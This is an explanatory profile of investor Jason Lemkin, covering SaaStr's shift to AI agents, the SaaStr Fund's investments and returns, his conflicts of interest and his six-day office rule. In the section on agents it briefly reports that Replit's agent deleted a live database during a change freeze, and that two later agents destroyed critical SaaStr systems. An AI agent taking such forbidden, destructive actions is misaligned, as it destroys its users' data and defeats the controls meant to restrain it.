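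Share prices reflect investors' expectations, and all three of those companies were still operating. Medallia, which sells customer-feedback software, is a harder case. According to JBarrows' *The SaaSpocalypse* (2026), the investment firm Thoma Bravo bought it for $6.4 billion in 2021 and loaded it with debt. Debt payments reached $300 million a year while the company earned $200 million. Thoma Bravo handed Medallia to the company's lenders and lost its entire $5.1 billion equity investment. Medallia still had products and customers, so it is alive in Lemkin's sense.

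Ball (2026), in *Living on a Razors Edge*, writes that newer companies are also at risk because every few weeks a new AI model can absorb a feature that a team spent months building. Ball complains that founders boast about how fast they reached $100 million of ARR and talk too little about keeping it. If customers can replace a product that quickly, subscriptions no longer offer much protection.

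Lemkin's own business, SaaStr, is an awkward example for him. It is far larger than $10 million, and in one year it lost three-quarters of its bigger sponsors, who by his account had no complaint about the event. Sponsorships are easier to drop than software that a company runs on, but treating sponsors well still did not keep them, and SaaStr survived by finding new ones.

Lemkin's position has changed a lot since 2013. In May 2026 he described a "fairly dark" post of his, which predicted that most traditional business-software leaders would slowly decline and perhaps seven would survive (Lemkin, 2026). He named Medallia as the cautionary example. By November he was arguing that "SaaS Isn't Dead. Old SaaS Is Dead", and he contrasted ServiceNow's fall with the growth of Sierra, an AI customer-service company that had added $150 million of ARR in one quarter.

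Lemkin doesn't accept every prediction of doom. SaaStr (2026) included in a list of failed forecasts the idea that companies would use AI to write their own replacements for Salesforce. That did not happen widely, and the established products gained AI agents instead.

The claim is true only in a narrow sense. A company with $10 million of recurring revenue and loyal customers is unlikely to vanish quickly because a bigger rival copies it, but it can still stop growing, shrink for years or become worthless to its shareholders. The famous cases also involve companies hundreds of times larger than the ones Lemkin was writing for, and a start-up that declines after reaching $12 million of recurring revenue rarely makes the news.

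### The "Godfather of SaaS"

Mercury says Lemkin has earned the nickname "the Godfather of SaaS" but doesn't say who gave it to him. CXOTalk's promotional page *Jason Lemkin, SaaStr* calls SaaStr the world's largest community for SaaS founders, a description SaaStr also uses for itself.

Other people in the business build on Lemkin's work, which is better evidence of his influence. Ben Murray, who makes a podcast for software operators and finance chiefs, devoted an episode to just two slides from Lemkin's 2026 keynote, according to the directory Poddtoppen. The slides sort software companies into four groups by how they are coping with AI. The general business press also features him in headlines, as Fortune did with *This investor won't back startups unless staff are in the office* (Fore, 2026).

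Lemkin's product recommendations call for more caution than his advice on running a company, because SaaStr has business ties to many of the firms he praises. He recommends Artisan, Monaco and Replit, for example. He uses their software to run SaaStr, so the praise may well be sincere, but all three also bought top-level sponsorships of its 2026 conference. Salesforce, which praises SaaStr's results in a customer story, is also its supplier.

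### Three people and more than twenty agents

SaaStr now calls itself SaaStr AI. It has gone from more than 20 employees to three, plus 20 to 30 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as writing sales emails and booking meetings. The change began partly by accident. According to SaaStr's session notes, Lemkin's last two salespeople quit during a SaaStr Annual, and he decided not to hire another. The agents send 70,000 personalised emails a month, ten times what the human team sent, according to the same notes.

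Lemkin says he didn't lay off most of the others either, and that they left when he asked them to learn new tools and work harder. He calls this "a filter" and denies that it was a failure of leadership. This is only the employer's account of why almost the entire staff resigned.

The results are real, but less dramatic than some of the numbers. Salesforce reports that one agent booked 614 sales meetings for SaaStr Annual, with an average deal size of about $85,000. Most of those meetings cannot have led to sales, because 614 deals of that size would have brought in $52 million, more than twice SaaStr's expected revenue for the year.

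The agents also need a lot of attention. In SaaStr's *The Agents, Episode 12*, Amelia Lerutte, the company's chief AI officer, describes an eight-hour day with them. She spent one hour on routine checks and the other seven on a job that began as an hour's work on a few web forms and grew into repairs to old pages. Ball doubts that companies can yet do without people to this extent, because those with many customers still need human account managers.

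Lemkin became known well beyond the software business in July 2025, when he was testing Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze meant to prevent changes. Lemkin asked publicly how "anyone on planet earth" could use such a tool in production.

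Less than a year later he was doing so himself. According to SaaStr (2026), he called himself a "Replit super-fan" at the 2026 conference and credited a Replit engineer who had explained why he kept running into trouble. But in October 2026 he wrote that in the previous few weeks two different agents had each destroyed something SaaStr could not run without. SaaStr restored what was lost from a copy within an hour each time.

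## Investing at Storm Ventures and the SaaStr Fund, 2013 to 2026

Lemkin has been investing since 2013, according to SaaStr. He began at Storm Ventures, the firm that had backed EchoSign, and by early 2015 he was a managing director there. The job gave him a record of investing an institution's money, which selling a company could not. In SaaStr's *Having recently raised one, I’ve learned a lot*, he writes that most limited partners want to see such a record from a new manager. He advises people who want their own fund to join an established firm first and back at least two companies that could become unicorns (private companies worth $1 billion or more).

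He left Storm in 2015 to invest alone. "At the end of the day, investing is mostly an individual contributor sport," he told Business Insider in *A VC who raised $70 million in 3 months explains why he left* (2016). Partners in a firm share the returns and may keep each other from repeating mistakes, but in his view each of them finds and judges deals alone. He wanted to bet on his own judgement, "right or wrong". His general advice about joining a venture firm is harsher. He warns that partners often can't stand each other and that one person may make all the decisions forever, though he doesn't say whether Storm was like that.

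Working alone lets Lemkin decide faster, and the SaaStr Fund tells founders that it can sometimes make an initial decision after one meeting. But nobody else has to agree to his investments, and he later lost $5 million on one that a sceptical partner might have stopped.

### The first fund

Lemkin announced the SaaStr Fund in June 2016, having raised $70 million in about three and a half months. Trusted Insight, a site for institutional investors, gives the amount in the securities filing as $68.2 million. Lemkin was the fund's only general partner, and the investor database Preqin lists the firm's total staff as one.

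Most of the money came from endowments, big universities and hedge funds, with a handful of venture capitalists. Lemkin turned away wealthy individuals. In StrictlyVC's *Jason Lemkin Just Raised a $70 Million Debut Fund*, he said he didn't want "unhappy customers", because someone investing directly in start-ups might make 50 times their money on one of them, while even an excellent small fund would make eight times and take 12 years. He seems not to have changed his mind. A written summary of a podcast, *Why Seed is Systemically Broken* (2024), reports him telling individuals to buy an index fund instead.

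Lemkin wanted venture capitalists as backers because of what he calls "second check risk". A seed investor puts in some of a company's first outside money, but the company will probably need more within a year or two. If nobody else invests, the seed investor must pay again or watch it fail. He therefore wanted some backers who could lead the next round and others who could invest later still. He said Emergence Capital, Social Capital and Bessemer Venture Partners were involved with his fund and had also invested in his companies. Hedge funds joined to find promising companies before they became expensive.

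This should help a company that is doing well, but it could backfire for a struggling one, since outsiders may wonder why investors who already know the company have refused.

The SaaStr Fund invests only in business software, and a company must have at least ten unaffiliated customers. FinSMEs, a start-up funding news site, reported that the fund usually invests $500,000 to $4 million. According to the fund's own page, a company should have roughly $100,000 to $2 million of annual recurring revenue and should not already have raised much more than $3 million to $4 million. The fund prefers founders who did not go to famous universities or work at fashionable technology companies, and it wants them to stay as chief executives permanently.

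Lemkin aimed to at least quadruple his investors' money, according to *This VC who sold his last startup for $400 million*. Because of fees, the fund's investments have to grow by more than that. Lemkin explains on SaaStr that venture firms typically charge 2% of the fund each year and keep 20% of the profits once the investors have their money back. If the SaaStr Fund charges that for ten years, fees take $13.6 million of its $68.2 million and leave $54.6 million to invest. To quadruple its investors' money, the fund would then have to receive about $324 million from its companies, or almost six dollars for each dollar invested. If it owned 10% of every company at the time of sale, those companies would have to sell for a combined $3.2 billion.

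### One $200 million fund or several

Published figures for the SaaStr Fund's size have grown. CXOTalk's undated biography of Lemkin says he has $90 million to invest. *Jason Lemkin on Why Founders Do Not Care About Their VCs Anymore* (2022), a page for Harry Stebbings's podcast 20VC, gives $100 million. The menu on SaaStr's site gave $200 million in November 2026.

The $200 million is probably the combined size of several funds. KANDO's *SaaStr Inc*, an entry in a company database, lists four: SaaStr Fund I, with $68.225 million, and SaaStr Fund II and two "Opportunity" funds, with no sizes given. Venture firms usually use the name "Opportunity" for funds that buy more shares in their most successful companies. If the four funds add up to $200 million, the three without listed sizes hold about $132 million together.

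Lemkin's pace of investing supports the same conclusion. The fund's page says he makes four or five investments a year. Five at the usual maximum of $4 million would total $20 million a year, so $200 million would cover the ten years since 2016. That would be an oddly large single fund for someone investing that slowly. The page's phrase "$200m+ to invest" is therefore misleading, since he must have invested much of the money already. The $90 million and $100 million figures could each be the size of the second fund or the total at the time.

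### What became of the companies

Lemkin made most of his best-known investments before the SaaStr Fund. When the fund closed in June 2016, FinSMEs published a list of his "current and prior" investments that included Talkdesk, Algolia, Pipedrive, Salesloft and Logikcull. He probably made these at Storm, though the SaaStr Fund may have bought more shares later. The list did not include Gorgias and RevenueCat, which SaaStr now counts among the fund's companies.

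The table gives his role as the fund's page describes it. Where two prices appear, the second comes from the investor directory Superscout or the 2024 podcast summary. The funding rounds for Gorgias and RevenueCat come from PipeSeed's *SaaStr Fund*, another directory.

| Company and product | Lemkin's role | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the SaaStr Fund** | | |
| Salesloft, software for sales teams | co-led seed round | sold for $2.5 billion or $2.3 billion |
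| Pipedrive, sales tracking for small firms | co-led seed round | sold for $1.25 billion or $1.5 billion |
| Logikcull, searches of legal documents | first venture investor | sold for $280 million or $300 million |
| Talkdesk, call-centre software | first venture investor | valued at $10 billion |
| Algolia, search for websites | first US venture investor | valued at $2.25 billion by November 2022 |
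| **Probably before the SaaStr Fund** | | |
| Greenhouse, hiring software | adviser; led seed round of Parklet, a related company | sold for $800 million |
| **SaaStr Fund** | | |
| Gorgias, customer service for online shops | not given | raised $29 million in May 2024 |
| RevenueCat, subscriptions for mobile apps | not given | raised $50 million in May 2025 |

Salesloft, Pipedrive and Logikcull had all been sold by May 2024, when Lemkin named them on the podcast as his best investments by cash returned. Talkdesk and Algolia had only valuations, which are based on the price that the latest investors paid for a small part of each company.

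He also has smaller stakes that his biographies sometimes do not distinguish from his main investments. TwentyThree lists Showpad, FrontApp, Influitive and BetterWorks as companies he advised or put a little money into, while FinSMEs lists BetterWorks as a full investment.

The fund claims returns of "10x+ over history" on its page and says that five of its first six seed investments became unicorns. 20VC's page for its 2024 episode *Why Seed is Systemically Broken* says instead that all of Lemkin's first five did, and names Pipedrive, Algolia, Talkdesk, Salesloft and RevenueCat. RevenueCat can't have been one of the first five, because Lemkin already had nine main investments in June 2016 and it wasn't among them. The other four did reach valuations above $1 billion, a remarkable result for a new investor.

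But those four reflect his years at Storm more than the SaaStr Fund. The "10x" has the same problem if it goes back to 2013, and the page doesn't specify whether it counts cash or paper valuations, or whether it is before or after fees. The podcast summary gives one hint about actual payouts. In it, Lemkin recalls telling himself near the end of a fund, which he doesn't name, that "we’re already in carry". Carry is the manager's share of the profits, so that fund's investments had by then earned back, at least on paper, everything its investors put in.

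The SaaStr Fund has also sold some of its investments. Lemkin (2026) wrote in July that a bigger company was buying one of the fund's older investments at 3.8 times the price at which the fund had invested, but that the fund would get back less than 1.6 times its money. That is less than 42% of what its original share of the company would have brought. New investors reduce everyone else's share each time a company raises money, and some have the right to be paid first.

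He bases his complaint that seed investing is "systemically broken" on the same arithmetic. His example, according to the podcast summary, is start-ups that leave Y Combinator, a training programme for founders, at a pre-money valuation of $25 million. A $4 million investment at that price buys 13.8% of the company. If the company then sells a fifth of itself to new investors in each of three later rounds, that stake shrinks to about 7%. He thinks a seed fund of $50 million to $100 million can no longer buy a large enough stake for one success to pay back the whole fund.

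### The investments he regrets

The largest mistake Lemkin described on the podcast was a $5 million loss. He had already invested in the company twice, and in 2021 he invested a third time almost automatically, without reviewing the business again. He now thinks later investments need as much scrutiny as the first.

He also counts as a loss a sale that returned five times his investment. The company sold for $100 million during the pandemic, after a bad senior hire had brought in 20 poor salespeople. Sales halved while spending rose sharply, and he believes the company could have been worth far more. It may have been Automile, which makes vehicle-tracking software. The fund's page lists Automile as sold for one billion Swedish kronor, roughly $100 million, and 20VC's *SaaStr's Jason Lemkin on The 3 Things You Want From Your LPs* (2017) lists it as his latest investment at the time. He regrets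 paying out the proceeds to his investors instead of reinvesting them in new companies.

Lemkin has a regret even about Pipedrive, saying he should have sold his stake when its founders left. The company had five founders, which he considers too many, and its product stopped improving. HubSpot, a bigger marketing-software company still run by its founders, entered Pipedrive's market and eventually dominated it.

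In SaaStr's *Looking Back on a Few Investments I Shouldn’t Have Made, One Sign Stands Out* (November 2026), Lemkin described investing in a software-testing company. Its founder told him how Salesforce tested its software. Lemkin replied that a Salesforce engineering chief had just described a quite different process to him, but the founder insisted that the engineering chief was wrong. Lemkin invested anyway because the company was growing fast, and he lost everything he put in.

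Lemkin concluded that founders must know their market "10,000% cold", even before they have revenue. They should be able to name every competitor, including one that started six weeks ago, and explain what each charges and which deals it wins. They should also know what the market leader does well, because anyone can list its weaknesses. He says several of his bad investments had founders who lacked this knowledge, but he doesn't say how many of his successful founders lacked it too.

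### How he chooses

Lemkin told Mercury about an older test for founders. Once he has seen some early customers, he asks, "Is she better than me, adjusted for time?" The adjustment means he is comparing a new founder with himself at the same stage.

On the podcast he put more weight on the pair running the company, ideally a chief executive who can sell and a chief technology officer who can build. His second call is with the chief technology officer, who has to demonstrate the product and name its biggest gaps. He says good ones answer within a minute, while weak ones hedge. He turns the company down if its software is slow at $1 million of ARR. He has also moved the financial checks to the start, and has his auditor look at bank statements before he spends much time on anything else.

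Lemkin requires much faster growth from companies he invests in than he describes in his advice to founders. The yearly growth he associates with initial traction works out to about 5% to 6% a month. Before investing, he wants 8% to 10% a month at $1 million in revenue, enough to multiply revenue by 2.5 to 3.1 in a year. He regrets every exception he has made. The podcast summary also says he wants companies to go from $1 million to $10 million in five quarters, which takes growth of almost 17% a month. A company growing 10% a month would need two years, so the five-quarter figure must describe an exceptional company rather than his minimum.

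Lemkin accepts that a company selling to small businesses may lose up to 3% or 4% of its customers a month. At those rates, it would lose between 31% and 39% of its customers in a year and would have to replace them before it could grow.

### Readers as a source of deals

Lemkin finds companies to invest in mainly through SaaStr. In 2016 he said he wanted to "only invest in this community" and spend less time trying to meet founders. The fund's page says there are "probably better sources of capital" for anyone who has never read a SaaStr post, heard the podcast or attended an event. It also welcomes emails from strangers and says several of the fund's best investments began that way. SaaStr gives Lemkin, who invests alone, a steady supply of founders who already trust his advice, so he doesn't need staff to find them.

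In return, he promises on the page to promote the fund's companies to SaaStr's more than one million followers, on its podcast and at its events. This creates a conflict of interest, because SaaStr presents itself as a guide to the software business while publicising companies that Lemkin partly owns. In SaaStr's round-up of news about the fund's companies, for example, he praises Gorgias's AI agent for customer-satisfaction scores that are often in the top 5%, and says that Owner, which automates marketing for small restaurants, has a vast market.

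Lemkin is open about these ties. He names the SaaStr Fund as the subject in the round-up's title, and Lemkin (2025) opens a December post by stating that he led the company's seed round. He presents the promotion as a benefit for founders but doesn't address what it means for readers.

Disclosure works less well for his general opinions. When he argues that seed prices are too high, he does so as a buyer who would gain if they fell. He could still be right, and he often publishes things that don't help him, including his losses and his advice that individuals avoid venture funds.

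### Six days in the office

In June 2026 Lemkin said on 20VC that he wanted "small, high-paid teams that work in the office over six days a week". He wasn't interested in investing in anything else, which he said was because other companies were "going to fail", not because he lacked empathy. Fore reported the remarks in Fortune.

His main reason is that new AI models and tools arrive almost every week, and he thinks a small team working side by side can respond faster than people at home. He accepts that remote work got companies through the pandemic, and that some employees may still do a full job in 15 to 20 hours. He also said he was talking about "a very narrow set of the universe", the few companies that could produce the returns a venture fund needs.

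Lemkin told employees to choose between getting rich and working shorter hours, and said that nobody makes $10 million by working 18 hours a week. Few people who work six days a week make that much either. To receive $10 million, an employee would need to own 0.4% of Salesloft at its sale price of $2.5 billion, or about 3.6% of Logikcull at $280 million. Most start-ups never sell for anything close to those amounts, so an employee who works long hours may never receive that money.

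Fore cites a Gallup poll in which every generation favoured a mix of home and office, and only 4% of millennials and 10% of baby boomers preferred to work entirely on site. The poll measured preferences, so it doesn't show that Lemkin is wrong about performance. It does suggest that his rule would put off many good candidates, which is a serious drawback for a company that depends on a few excellent people.

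He also compares two extremes, more than six days in the office and 20 hours a week at home. A team that works five full days, some of them at home, fits neither, and he offered no figures showing that such teams do worse. Other Bay Area start-ups have adopted similar hours, modelled on China's "996" schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, but that doesn't show that the hours work. His own investments won't show whether the rule works if he now backs only companies that follow it.
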